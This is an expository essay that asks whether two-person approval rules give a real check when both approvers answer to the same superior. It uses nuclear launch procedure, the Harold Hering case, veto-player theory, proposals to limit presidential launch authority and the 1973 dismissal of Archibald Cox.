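# Whether keyholders who answer to the same superior provide a real second key

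## What a second key protects against

Two officers in the launch centre of an American land-based nuclear missile must turn their keys at the same time to launch it, and the locks are too far apart for one officer to reach both. This is the best-known use of the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together to take a dangerous step. But both officers serve in one military hierarchy, and someone above them can order both to turn their keys, so it is unclear what the second key adds. The same doubt arises in any organisation whose two approvers answer to the same leader, including AI companies whose safety officers report to the chief executive.

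A second key here means a second person's approval, without which an action cannot go ahead. A keyholder is a person whose approval is required and who can therefore block the action. A shared superior is a person both keyholders answer to.

### Approval and advice

The two-person rule covers much more of nuclear weapons work than launches. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official handbook on the arsenal, describes it as the most important aspect of procedural security. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, at least two people must be present, both of whom have passed a reliability screening and know the task. U.S. Air Force Instruction 91-104, issued in 2013, has units mark out "no-lone zones" for this purpose and expects each team member to be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly.

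*Two-man rule*, on the website The President and the Bomb, quotes the Air Force's stated aim that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* gives a similar definition, under which no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. Both describe the danger of one person acting without a partner, which is a different problem from a commander giving the same order to both partners. The Department of Defense's overall standard for the arsenal is that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise, so a second key that stopped an authorised launch would count as a defect.

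An adviser, however senior, cannot block an action as a keyholder can. Before a nuclear strike the President would confer with the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders and advisers, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, but the decision is the President's alone. This power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent is known as sole authority, and the President keeps it even if every adviser objects. Approval differs from consultation in what happens when the second person does nothing, since the action stalls if she holds a key but goes ahead if she only advises.

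Keyholders also differ in what they must check before they approve. Some must confirm who gave the order. Missile crews do this by comparing a code in the message with a code from a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks so that neither officer can open it alone. Higher up, according to Brookings, the Secretary of Defense or another official would generally verify that the order came from the President.

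Another task is to confirm that stated conditions hold, for example that technicians have followed the procedure or that a required test has a passing result. Judging whether the action is right requires much more, because the keyholder then needs reasons as well as codes and checklists. A keyholder who only confirms the sender can do so perfectly and still help carry out a terrible order. She knows that the order is authentic, meaning that it comes from the person entitled to give it, but not whether it is lawful. The missile officer Harold Hering asked about this gap.

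### Where a bad action can come from

The value of a second key depends on the source of the bad action, and there are five to consider.

The most ordinary problem a second key protects against is one keyholder's mistake, such as misreading a code or doing a step out of order. Engineers have dealt with a similar problem inside the warhead. A stronglink is a switch that isolates the weapon's firing circuit until it receives one particular pattern of pulses. Modern American weapons have two stronglinks, typically with different patterns, and the Department of Defense explains that a flaw may then cause one to fail while the other still protects the weapon. It is harder to make two people independent. If the same superior trained both keyholders and both read the same message, they might misread it in the same way.

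A keyholder may also intend harm. The Department of Defense tries to keep such people away from weapons by conducting a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a personnel file check and an interview, followed by periodic re-evaluations. The second key is meant to stop a malicious keyholder whom this screening misses. The open questions are whether he can obtain the other keyholder's approval by deceit or rank, and whether it matters who their superior is when that superior has no part in the plan.

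A second key can also protect against a forged order, whether it comes from an outsider or from an insider who lacks the authority to give it. Even when both keyholders are honest and careful, this protection depends on whether each checks the order or one relies on the other. A habit of promptly obeying the same superior may help anyone who can imitate him.

Collusion between the keyholders defeats the arrangement, since it supplies both approvals. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002), a study of how the need for several agreements affects what governments can do, cites James Madison's argument in the *Federalist* that "sinister combinations" between two legislative chambers are less probable the less alike the chambers are. When two keyholders share a superior, common supervision may make a conspiracy easier to detect, but a common unit and common loyalties may make it easier to form.

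The remaining risk is that the superior makes a bad decision. In this case, the order is authentic, the stated conditions are met, and both keyholders are competent and loyal. The second key protects against the decision only if one of them would refuse and the refusal would stand.

### What it means to answer to the same superior

"Answers to" is an imprecise phrase. A reporting line usually appears on an organisation chart as a single line, but it determines who directs, assesses, pays and can dismiss a person. Each of these powers could lead to a second approval in a different way.

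The plainest of a superior's powers is command, which lets them order a keyholder to approve. According to Brookings, the default chain of command in the American armed forces runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commands, and those in uniform must obey lawful orders or face a court-martial. Few civilian employers can threaten anything comparable, so in a company a superior's other powers probably matter more.

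A superior may also be able to appoint keyholders who are likely to agree, before any dispute arises. Removal power lets the superior dismiss and replace a keyholder after a dispute, and a keyholder who expects this may comply in advance. Control over pay and promotion works more slowly and leaves less of a trace. The superior doesn't need to give an order or make a threat if the keyholder knows who will write her next assessment.

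A superior who controls what a keyholder sees and what she is asked has a different kind of power over her, one that works even if she is neither afraid nor reluctant. A keyholder who must confirm that a test went well can go only by the results that reach her. If the superior asks, "Have the engineers completed the checklist?", she may answer truthfully and approve something she would have blocked if asked whether to proceed at all.

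Finally, a superior may be able to bypass the keyholder by proceeding without her approval or by getting someone else's instead. The President has some room to do this because, according to Brookings, federal law lets him create alternative chains of command. The two-person rule itself also leaves a little room. According to The President and the Bomb, *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* allows departures from the rule on grounds that include an emergency that immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon, though war plan exercises do not count as emergencies. Such exceptions are sensible, but they let whoever can declare the emergency suspend the second key.

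A shared superior may hold only some of these powers over each keyholder. Both keyholders might take daily instructions from the same manager, while only an outside board can dismiss one of them. A government may appoint a judge but then be unable to command her, cut her salary or remove her. It is therefore more useful to ask which powers a superior holds over each keyholder than whether they share a superior.

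### The absorption rule

In Tsebelis's formal theory of politics, a veto player is any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, so a keyholder is a veto player over one action. Under his absorption rule, a veto player is absorbed, and adds no constraint, if its preferences lie within the unanimity core of the others, which is the set of policies that those others could not all agree to replace. Tsebelis points out that counting veto players may therefore mislead, because a large proportion of them may be absorbed.

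Suppose a factory tests each batch of a hazardous product for ten days, and nobody can change that number unless all the keyholders approve. Each keyholder has an ideal number of days and prefers whatever is closer to it. Anna's ideal is 2 and Carl's is 8. Carl will accept anything between 6 and 10, because 6 is as far from his ideal as the present 10. Anna will accept any reduction, so the two can agree on anything between 6 and 10.

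If Ben, whose ideal is 5, also gets a key, the range of possible agreements remains 6 to 10, because he too will accept any reduction from 10. He can block an agreement, but he never wants to block one that Anna and Carl have both approved. But Dora, whose ideal is 9, will accept only numbers between 8 and 10, so her key rules out everything from 6 up to 8 that the others would have allowed.

This holds generally because a person prefers a proposal to the status quo exactly when her ideal lies on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If Anna's and Carl's ideals both lie on that side, so does every ideal between them. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) proves the same result for policies with several dimensions, using a plane through the midpoint. The article also shows that the player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer has an advantage. If only Anna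 and Carl held keys, Carl would propose 8 days and Anna would propose barely more than 6, and either proposal would pass. Choosing the proposal can therefore change the outcome by nearly two days of testing, even when every keyholder votes freely.

Absorption describes subordinates best where a superior has chosen keyholders who want what he wants. But when the superior is the only other veto player, the core is just his own ideal point, so he absorbs a keyholder completely only if her ideal point is the same as his. Tsebelis shows how absorption can change with the example of the French president, who has to sign government ordinances. When the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, his signature adds no constraint. When François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign. His veto was real, but the majority got around it by introducing the same measures as ordinary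 bills, which did not need his consent.

Keyholders appointed by the same people may also agree less than their shared appointment suggests. Tsebelis expects judges whom the governing parties select to be absorbed as a rule, meaning that their veto adds no further constraint. Steffen Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, objects that the parties may choose judges who share their broad aims but translate those aims into policy differently. In Germany, both parties and judges accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. The parties weigh this principle against budgets, elections and efficiency, and almost always come to favour unequal treatment, while the Constitutional Court has to look for legally defensible solutions. The court therefore became a crucial veto player in tax policy. A keyholder with a narrow and definite duty might likewise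 make decisions that the superior who picked her did not expect.

The rule fits badly when a subordinate disagrees in private but approves anyway. Tsebelis's players accept only what they prefer to the status quo. He excludes cases in which someone receives a payoff for accepting more, because such payoffs would make almost any outcome acceptable. A superior who sets pay and promotion can offer such payoffs. Ganghof measures how much a player will accept with a "sacrifice ratio", which divides the largest distance from her ideal that she will accept by the distance between her ideal and the status quo. Tsebelis's players have a ratio of one. A small party may have a higher ratio if it is willing to accept some loss on policy to stay in government.

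The same arithmetic applies to an employee. Suppose Dora is the keyholder and her superior wants 7 days of testing. The status quo is 1 day from her ideal and his proposal is 2 days from it, so she will refuse unless her ratio is at least two. If she fears for her job, her ratio may well be that high, and she will sign. Her approval will look the same on paper as that of a colleague who thought 7 days was right.

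The two cases call for different remedies. Ganghof distinguishes a party's cohesion, which is how close its members' preferences are, from its discipline, which is their willingness to follow the leaders' commands. Absorption is a matter of cohesion, while Dora's signature is a matter of discipline and might change if someone else had the power to pay and dismiss her. The colleague who agreed all along would still approve under that arrangement. She may notice a wrong number or a forged signature as readily as Dora would, but she will stop her superior over the length of testing only if she changes her mind.

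## Harold Hering's question and the difference between an authentic and a lawful order

Dora, in the example above, signs against her own judgement because her superior controls her job. The US Air Force is stricter with its missile crews, who must turn their keys without judging the order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to join a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful, and the question ended his career.

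### From the president to the crew

Sole authority began as a restraint on the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, just after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman learned that the army would have a third atomic bomb ready in about a week. He replied that nobody was to drop it without his express permission, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017). The National Security Council adopted the principle in 1948. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if a major attack left no time to reach him, but later presidents withdrew such permissions, as the researcher Mackenzie Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025). The resulting procedure places much stricter limits on soldiers acting without the president than on the president's own decisions.

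Most of the legal work happens before any crisis. Planners at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, prepare a set of strike options, and lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict. Under that law, an attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish between combatants and civilians, and not harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. A military aide who stays near the president carries the options in a briefcase known as the football. If the president wants something else, planners can draw up a new option, which lawyers also review, but more quickly.

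This review covers the option, but not the circumstances in which a president might choose it. Lawyers might find that a strike on a missile base would be lawful in response to an attack, but they cannot know that the president will order it only in response to one.

When the president confers with his advisers, someone could question whether a strike was lawful or wise, but the time available depends on who starts the conversation. The political scientist Peter Feaver drew this distinction at a November 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). If the military wakes the president because it has detected an attack, he has less than ten minutes to decide, whereas if the president wakes the military, there may be no deadline. No law requires him to consult anyone in either case. Elizabeth Kos's *A Sobering Duty*,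 a study of each president's experience with sole authority, finds that presidents did consult their advisers but did not always take the advice.

To give the order, the president uses a code from a card known as the biscuit to identify himself to a command centre, probably the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The code confirms his identity, but not whether he is sober, well informed or sane. In *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, Wellerstein (2017) writes that, as far as he can tell, nobody screens the president the way the Department of Defense screens the people who handle nuclear weapons.

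The command centre then turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which staff could send within a minute of hearing the president's decision. The message contains the number of the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and codes that unlock the missiles, but it has no field for the president's reasons.

The two officers in the launch centre authenticate the message, enter the plan number into a computer, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the stated time. They do not learn why the president wants to launch or whether anyone advised against it.

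Even a refusal at this point might not stop the launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew that turns its keys casts a "vote" to launch, and two votes are enough. As Knight-Boyle points out, six officers could refuse and the launch could still go ahead if the other four made up two complete crews. One officer's refusal blocks only that crew's vote, so stopping the squadron requires at least one refusal in each of four crews.

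### The missing check

Hering had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War and wanted to stay close to the front line when the Air Force began moving pilots of his age to desk jobs. More than forty years later, he told Radiolab what happened next, reading from the letter he had written at the time.

Hering's instructors at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California taught the crew procedures in detail. Each officer decoded the order, then the two compared results. Both carried sidearms in case one tried to force the other. Hering says he was "very satisfied" with the checks at the crew level.

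A few weeks into the course, the class discussed pre-emptive strikes, in which the United States would attack first. Hering noticed that he had heard a great deal about checks on crews and nothing about checks on the president. He says there was "a complete void or blackout" at the level where the order begins. After class, he asked the instructor about it privately, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

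In his letter, Hering wrote that he might one day have to launch because of an "invalid, unlawful order", and asked how he could be sure he was taking part in a justifiable act. He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with a conflict of conscience. He would have to put blind faith in one man's judgement, which might depend on health, personality or politics.

The Air Force removed Hering from the course about six days before graduation. Superior officers told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he did not need to know the answer. At one meeting, an official offered to tear up the question so that everyone could forget it, but Hering still wanted a reply. When he finally asked for a different posting, the Air Force refused. It also withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, took him off flying duty, withdrew his top secret clearance and permanently disqualified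 him from its reliability programme.

Before a board of inquiry, Hering argued that his oath as an officer required him to carry out only lawful orders. According to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote about the case in Slate, the Air Force held that Hering had no "need to know" how to recognize a lawful launch order. Hering told an interviewer that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The *New York Times* reported that an Air Force panel had recommended his discharge. His appeals lasted two years, so they must have ended in about 1975. The Air Force then ordered him to retire, and he became a truck driver.

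In 1976, a House committee held hearings on the president's authority and the first use of nuclear weapons. The published hearings include a *Parade* magazine article about Hering, "Who pushes the button?", which is how Wellerstein came across the case. Neither chamber's foreign relations committee held another hearing on the topic for 41 years.

### What Hering promised

General Russell Dougherty, who led Strategic Air Command, gave a very different account in a statement that Radiolab read to Hering. Dougherty said he had examined the record thoroughly, and that Hering had said several times that he would turn his key but had immediately added a personal condition each time. By Dougherty's account, Hering would do it if he thought the order was legal, if he thought the circumstances called for a launch, or if he was convinced that it was a rational moral necessity. Hering replied, "Nowhere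 did I say that," and called the statement false.

The board's transcript might settle the matter, but neither man's account quotes it. Hering's letter supports him up to a point, since he promises to turn the key and complains about having to do so blindly, but doesn't make the promise conditional. Rosenbaum's account in Slate is more ambiguous, because a commander could easily hear a condition in it. Rosenbaum describes Hering telling the board that he did not want to disobey any lawful order but felt a responsibility to be sure that a launch order was lawful.

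Dougherty's list also mixes two kinds of condition. An officer who insists on judging for himself whether the circumstances call for a launch is claiming a veto over the president's policy. But an officer who will obey only a legal order is adding no condition of his own, because military law already limits his duty to lawful orders. If Dougherty counted legality as a personal reservation, he was in effect asking for crews who would obey any authentic order, lawful or not.

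Many years later, Hering told Rosenbaum that he agreed with a plea that nobody should ever turn a launch key, and that perhaps he had been a poor match for the job. These remarks make Dougherty's doubts easier to understand, but they are poor evidence of what Hering told the board in the 1970s.

### Two keys and one author

Hering's worry can be put as an argument about the second key:

1. Each crew member must turn the key on receiving an authentic order.
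2. Neither may decide whether to comply by judging the merits of the order.
3. Both act on the same order from the same president.
4. So if the president gives a bad order and it is authentic, both will turn their keys, just as they would for a good one.

The second key therefore gives no protection against the person who wrote the order. This conclusion follows from the premises, and it would be the same with ten keys. But it doesn't undermine the checks that satisfied Hering, because a crew member who would never question the president may still refuse a partner who wants to launch without the president's order.

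A defender might reply that people do not always act as they were trained to, so every additional officer adds a chance of refusal. This has some force for two keys in one launch centre. If each officer independently had a one in ten chance of refusing a terrible order, the pair would withhold their vote 19 times in 100.

The voting rule removes most of that protection. If each of the ten officers in a squadron has the same one in ten chance of refusing, refusals would stop the launch only about once in 180 times. Even if every officer were as likely to refuse as to obey, the launch would go ahead more than a third of the time. These chances are invented, and real officers would not decide independently, since they share the same training and receive the same message. Still, the arithmetic shows that the Air Force has arranged the crews so that a few scattered refusals would not stop a launch.

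Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading researcher on nuclear command, thought crews were unlikely to refuse in any case. He told Radiolab that training had conditioned them "almost like a Pavlovian dog".

### The duty to refuse

Under military law, American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this applies to nuclear orders too. When Senator Ben Cardin asked whether he would have disobeyed a president who ordered a first strike that failed the legal test of proportionality, Kehler said he would have.

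But Kehler was speaking of commanders. He had spent much of his early career in launch centres, where he said he had no way to know whether a target was legal and relied on the people above him to establish that. As commander, he considered it his job to clear up legal concerns on behalf of the crews. Brian McKeon, a former senior Pentagon official, told the same hearing that the system is meant to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant that decision.

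Senator Marco Rubio gave the example of soldiers ordered to enter a village full of civilians and kill everybody. Those soldiers can see the village and know that the order is criminal. A missile crew has the same duty to refuse such an order, but it sees only a plan number and has almost no way to recognise one. For crews, the first premise is therefore legally wrong, though it comes close to describing what would happen.

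Kehler said that if he had doubted an order as commander, he would have told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler answered, "I do not know exactly," and said that the human factor would then come into play. McKeon supposed that the president would tell the defence secretary to order the commander to act and, if the commander still resisted, would replace either the secretary or the commander. He added that this would be a constitutional crisis.

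Kehler's uncertainty is understandable, since no president has put the question to the test. But he had held the post for almost three years and believed he had a duty to refuse. If even he did not know what refusing would achieve, it is hard to count his refusal as a second key.

A commander would also need to know how unlawful an order has to be before he may refuse it. Senator Todd Young asked whether the test was that no reasonable person could think the strike necessary or proportionate. McKeon knew of no strict standard, and Kehler could not describe one offhand. Feaver said officers presume an order is legal when it comes through the chain of command. That presumption is probably stronger when the president picks an option that lawyers have already approved. In a written answer after the hearing, Kehler said further legal discussion would be appropriate if the actual situation differed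 completely from the one the planners had considered.

The witnesses disagreed about which body of law might make an order unlawful. McKeon argued that the Constitution requires the president to get authorisation from Congress before starting a nuclear war, unless an attack is under way or imminent. Kehler accepted that officers would ask whether an order had this kind of legal authority, and Feaver thought they might conclude that the president's powers as commander in chief were enough. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees no legal barrier to first use apart from the law of armed conflict. An officer who wanted to obey the law could find respectable support for either view of whether the president needs authorisation from Congress.

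The Research Service also expects that legal doubts would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Kehler moved toward this view in a 2025 interview with Knight-Boyle, saying that someone who receives an unexpected order should raise a hand "and not say 'no'" but ask for more information. This could help, because an angry president who has to explain himself to several senior officers may calm down or change his mind. Feaver stressed that such a president would need the cooperation of many people, who would all be asking questions.

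Wellerstein is less reassured. He accepts that the armed forces would somehow avoid an obviously deranged order, but he worries more about a rash or ill-advised one that looks reasonable on the surface. He does not trust officers to stop such an order if they receive it in the correct format on a secure channel. In his view, counting on the system to fail at the right moment is no real check. The law partly supports his concern, since an order can be extremely unwise and still lawful, in which case officers have no duty to refuse it.

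### The defence secretary and the chairman

The defence secretary seems a more likely keyholder than any general, because the secretary is a civilian and the president's deputy in military matters. But accounts differ on the secretary's role in a launch, and some of those accounts come from the government.

Under a 1974 Department of Defense directive, the president's orders went first to the defence secretary, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then passed them on to the commanders. The statute that McKeon cited to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also includes the secretary. But 2015 Air Force doctrine, which Wellerstein found, has the president's order go through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commanders and doesn't mention the secretary.

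Radiolab asked William Perry, defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, whether a launch required him. "No," he said, and the forces would carry out the president's order without calling the secretary to check. Blair agreed that the secretary was only an adviser. He read the 1974 directive as an attempt to make communications survive an attack, partly by letting the Pentagon's war room send the launch order straight to the crews. In his view, even the general at Strategic Command became less critical to carrying it out.

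Wellerstein had earlier thought that the secretary might be a necessary link, but Perry's answer and the 2015 doctrine led him to conclude that the secretary is not in the nuclear chain of command. Given the statute, that may go too far, though the president can set up a different chain that leaves the secretary out. The sources disagree about whether the order passes through the secretary, and none shows that it needs the secretary's consent.

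The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is not a keyholder either. In a September 2021 memorandum to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, General Mark Milley, then chairman, wrote that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not to the chain of command. If the president ordered a launch, the chairman would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed" of the implications. The chairman could then object and perhaps delay the process. Perry thought that a chairman might try to disobey, but would face legal consequences such as a court-martial. When Wellerstein presented his findings at Harvard, two members of the audience pointed out that "the chairman" in military doctrine usually means a whole staff, so there may be no single person whose refusal would count.

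Officials may have tried to create an informal check. In 1974, as the Watergate scandal worsened, President Nixon was drinking heavily and had boasted that he could leave the room and cause tens of millions of deaths within half an hour. James Schlesinger, his defence secretary, reportedly sent word down the chain of command that anyone who received "unusual orders" from the president should check with him before acting. Slate describes this instruction only as reported, and cites no document or named recipient.

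If Schlesinger did issue the instruction, it might have worked for a time as a second key, because an officer who followed it would have waited for the secretary, who could have said no. But it would have depended on officers preferring an informal request from Schlesinger to a direct order from his superior. It would also have been little use to the crews, because an unusual order looks the same as any other once the command centre has encoded it, so the officers there would have had to notice that something was wrong. Milley's conference is a more established part of the procedure, but its stated purpose is to authenticate and inform, which doesn't include a power to refuse.

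### The case for obedience

The Air Force had a serious reason for wanting crews who would not ask Hering's question. Nuclear deterrence works by convincing an enemy that an attack will bring retaliation. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if the other side doubts the response. An enemy who believed that American crews would stop to consider whether an order was moral might be tempted to strike first. On this view, reliable crews make a launch less likely.

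Feaver sees a dilemma in requiring that nuclear weapons always work on the president's order and never without it, because a measure that serves one aim can undermine the other. Each additional person who can refuse a bad order might also refuse a necessary one, or be dead or out of reach when it comes.

The other defence is that voters choose the president partly on whether they trust him or her with nuclear weapons, while nobody elects a general or a launch officer. Rubio warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee against "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disliked. The Air Force doctrine that Wellerstein quotes treats nuclear use as always a political decision rather than a military one. Truman had a similar motive in 1945, since he feared that the military would use any new weapon it had. Letting officers veto the president on policy grounds would replace one unchecked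 decision-maker with several unelected ones.

Both defences are strong when applied to crews. Two junior officers with a plan number and a few minutes are badly placed to judge a war, and they should not try. But the deterrence argument depends on speed, which matters most when missiles are already on their way. Hering's doubts began with a lesson on striking first, a decision that may allow hours or days to deliberate. In response to proposals to limit first use, Kehler argued that nobody can foresee every scenario, and that an enemy's uncertainty about when the United States would use nuclear weapons helps to deter attack. This is a reason for caution about rigid limits, but it does not show that a president with time to spare must be able to act without anyone else's agreement.

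The democratic argument counts against giving the second key to a general, but not obviously against giving it to another elected official, as some proposals would. Senator Edward Markey added that advisers and commanders may be a weak check because the president has "pretty much" hired them all. That is likely to worry voters who doubt the president's judgement more than those who trust it.

By his own account, Hering assumed that a check on the president existed and wanted confirmation of it, not a veto of his own. With that confirmation, he could have turned his key with a clear conscience. Such a check matters more when crews are obedient, because no one is likely to resist an order after it leaves the command centre.

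Under present law, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order. The Research Service lists several bills on first use, including the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, and one that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

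## A superior who can dismiss, replace or bypass the keyholders

A bill that makes the defence secretary notify Congress before a launch creates no second key, because nobody in Congress would have to agree. Two other proposals would require two specified officials to approve before a president could use nuclear weapons. The two proposals specify different officials, mainly because a president can dismiss some officials and not others.

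### Who should share the launch decision

Betts and Waxman (2017) propose the narrower plan in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*. It grew out of a study group at Columbia University and covers only the first use of nuclear weapons. The defence secretary or a designee would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. Neither certificate would be necessary once an enemy had attacked, so Betts and Waxman reject the criticism that their procedure would dangerously slow a response.

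Betts and Waxman expect three benefits from requiring two senior officials to certify the order. The president would have to deliberate with at least two senior officials, and an unhinged aide or a hacker would find it harder to pass off a false order as real. The law would also support officers further down who resisted an order to start a nuclear war without good reason, so their refusal would no longer be plain insubordination. But Betts and Waxman also want to protect the president's power. Officers might now disobey a justified order because they doubt it, and they would have less reason to doubt it once both officials had certified it.

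Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, object that the president can dismiss both of these officials at any time. A president who could not get their approval could dismiss them, and then their replacements, until someone agreed.

Their own plan gives the two keys to the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president cannot dismiss either. Either could veto the plan of attack, but they would not help choose it. The rule would apply to retaliation as well as first use, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession and could quickly connect them to the command centre. If the command centre could not reach both in time, the president could go ahead with the approval of one, or alone.

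The plans also differ in what they ask the keyholders to check. The defence secretary in the Betts and Waxman plan certifies only that the order is "definitely from the commander in chief". That leaves only the attorney general to object to a bad order from the president, and only if the strike is unlawful, not if it is lawful but foolish. Gronlund and colleagues ask both keyholders to judge whether the president is mentally fit and whether the attack is lawful. The Union of Concerned Scientists' 2019 fact sheet *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority*, which is based on their article, adds that either keyholder could veto a launch they thought unwise.

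Keyholders with secure tenure may still side with their superior. A vice president has usually run on the president's ticket, and the Speaker may belong to the same party, so the absorption rule may apply to both. But the president could not dismiss either of them for refusing, whereas a defence secretary who refused might be out of a job within minutes.

Each plan also leaves a way around the keyholders. Under the Betts and Waxman plan, someone has to decide whether an enemy attack is under way, and a president who wanted to avoid the certificates would have a reason to say it was. Under the other plan, officers who answer to the president would report whether they could reach the vice president and the Speaker. Both exceptions are hard to avoid if the country must be able to respond after a surprise attack.

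A president could also withdraw the requirement itself. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive branch to adopt their procedure voluntarily, but believe Congress could impose it if necessary. The Union of Concerned Scientists holds that Congress can endorse such a change but only the administration can make it. If that is right, the keyholders could block the president only as long as the president kept the requirement in place.

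### What a dismissal would undo

The threat of dismissal affects the three benefits unequally, and it hardly weakens the protection against false orders. A hacker who imitates the president cannot dismiss the defence secretary, and a secretary who asks the president in person whether the order is real will quickly learn that it isn't.

The president's power to dismiss the keyholders weakens deliberation without ending it. The president would still have to put the order to two people and hear their answers, and dismissing them would take time. Betts and Waxman mention delay only as a criticism to answer, but when nobody is attacking the United States, delay may be the procedure's most useful effect. Other officials might hear about the order in the meantime, and dismissing a defence secretary during a crisis would alarm many of them.

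The officers' legal footing is the most fragile. Until both certificates exist, a commander has a much clearer reason to wait than General Kehler had under the present rules. But once a compliant replacement signs, the paperwork supports the president. An officer who might have questioned a bare order would now have to overrule the acting attorney general on a point of law. The officer could still ask whether the replacement had validly taken office, though few officers would want to settle that question at short notice.

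### How quickly replacements wear down two keys

An invented example shows how much the protection from a second key depends on the number of replacements a superior can make. Suppose a president gives a bad order that needs two approvals. Each person he asks, for either key, refuses with probability s, independently of everyone else. If someone refuses, the president can dismiss that person and ask a replacement, up to k times for each key.

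The superior fails to obtain a given key only if the original keyholder and all k replacements refuse, which has probability s^(k+1). He therefore obtains a given key with probability 1 − s^(k+1), and both keys with probability (1 − s^(k+1))². If four in five people would refuse (s = 0.8), the chances are as follows.

| Replacements allowed for each key (k) | Chance of obtaining one key | Chance of obtaining both |
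|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Without replacements, requiring a second approval cuts the order's chance of passing from 0.20 to 0.04. With ten replacements for each key, it cuts the chance only from 0.91 to 0.84, so the second key adds very little. If the defence secretary certified only the sender's identity, the middle column would describe the Betts and Waxman plan, since only the attorney general might refuse.

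Now suppose that the president can replace keyholders without limit, but that each dismissal has a probability q of provoking outsiders, such as members of Congress, other cabinet members or the public, to stop the order. Let p be the chance of obtaining one key. The person asked agrees with probability 1 − s. With probability s(1 − q), the person refuses and is dismissed without provoking anyone to intervene, and the president again has a chance p of obtaining the key. So p = (1 − s) + s(1 − q)p, which gives p = (1 − s)/(1 − s(1 − q)). The chance of obtaining both keys is p².

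With s = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the bad order passes with probability 0.21. If q were zero, the order would always pass eventually, as long as each keyholder had some chance of giving in, however small. When dismissals are risky for the president, braver keyholders help a great deal, because he has to dismiss more of them. Raising s to 0.95, with q still at 0.3, cuts the probability to about 0.02.

The assumption of independence is probably the least realistic. At the opposite extreme, everyone might judge the order the same way, so that all refuse in four cases out of five and all agree in the fifth. The order would then pass with probability 0.2, however many people the president dismissed. That is a weaker safeguard than the independent case's 0.04 if the president cannot replace anyone, but a stronger one from the second replacement onwards. Dismissals help a superior most when people's judgements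 differ, because he can keep looking for someone who will agree.

Assuming that replacements are as likely to refuse as the people they replace also makes the second key look more protective than it is, because a president would look for replacements likely to agree. If the original keyholders each refuse with probability 0.8 and hand-picked replacements with probability 0.4, one replacement for each key gives the president both approvals with probability 0.46. That is higher than if he could try three replacements for each key who were as likely to refuse as the originals. However, a replacement who has just seen her predecessor dismissed for refusing may take the decision more seriously than she otherwise would.

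The formula with q also assumes that outsiders intervene in time. Whether they do depends on how long the action takes and whether anyone can reverse it, as two disputes over the attorney general's signature show.

### October 1973

Richard Nixon's attorney general, Elliot Richardson, appointed Archibald Cox as special prosecutor to investigate the Watergate scandal. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would dismiss Cox only for extraordinary improprieties, and Justice Department rules left that decision to the attorney general. Nixon therefore needed someone else to sign Cox's dismissal.

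On Saturday 20 October 1973, after Cox refused to drop his demand for tapes of White House conversations, Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, was next in line, and as acting attorney general he dismissed Cox that evening.

In the formula's terms, Nixon needed only two replacements for one key. The department's order of succession supplied both, so he did not have to nominate anybody or wait for the Senate. The three men also had different reasons to refuse. Richardson had given the Senate a personal promise, whereas Bork had not and thought the president was entitled to have his order carried out. People who refuse on principle may still want the refusals to stop at some point. By Bork's account, Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay on afterwards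 because they feared the department would be left without leaders.

The refusals helped to defeat the purpose of dismissing Cox, though they did not save his job. The public reacted so strongly that Nixon agreed within days to hand over the tapes Cox had wanted, and members of Congress introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. On 1 November the administration named a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who took his demand for more tapes to the Supreme Court. Later that month a federal judge ruled that Cox's dismissal was illegal. Nixon resigned in August 1974.

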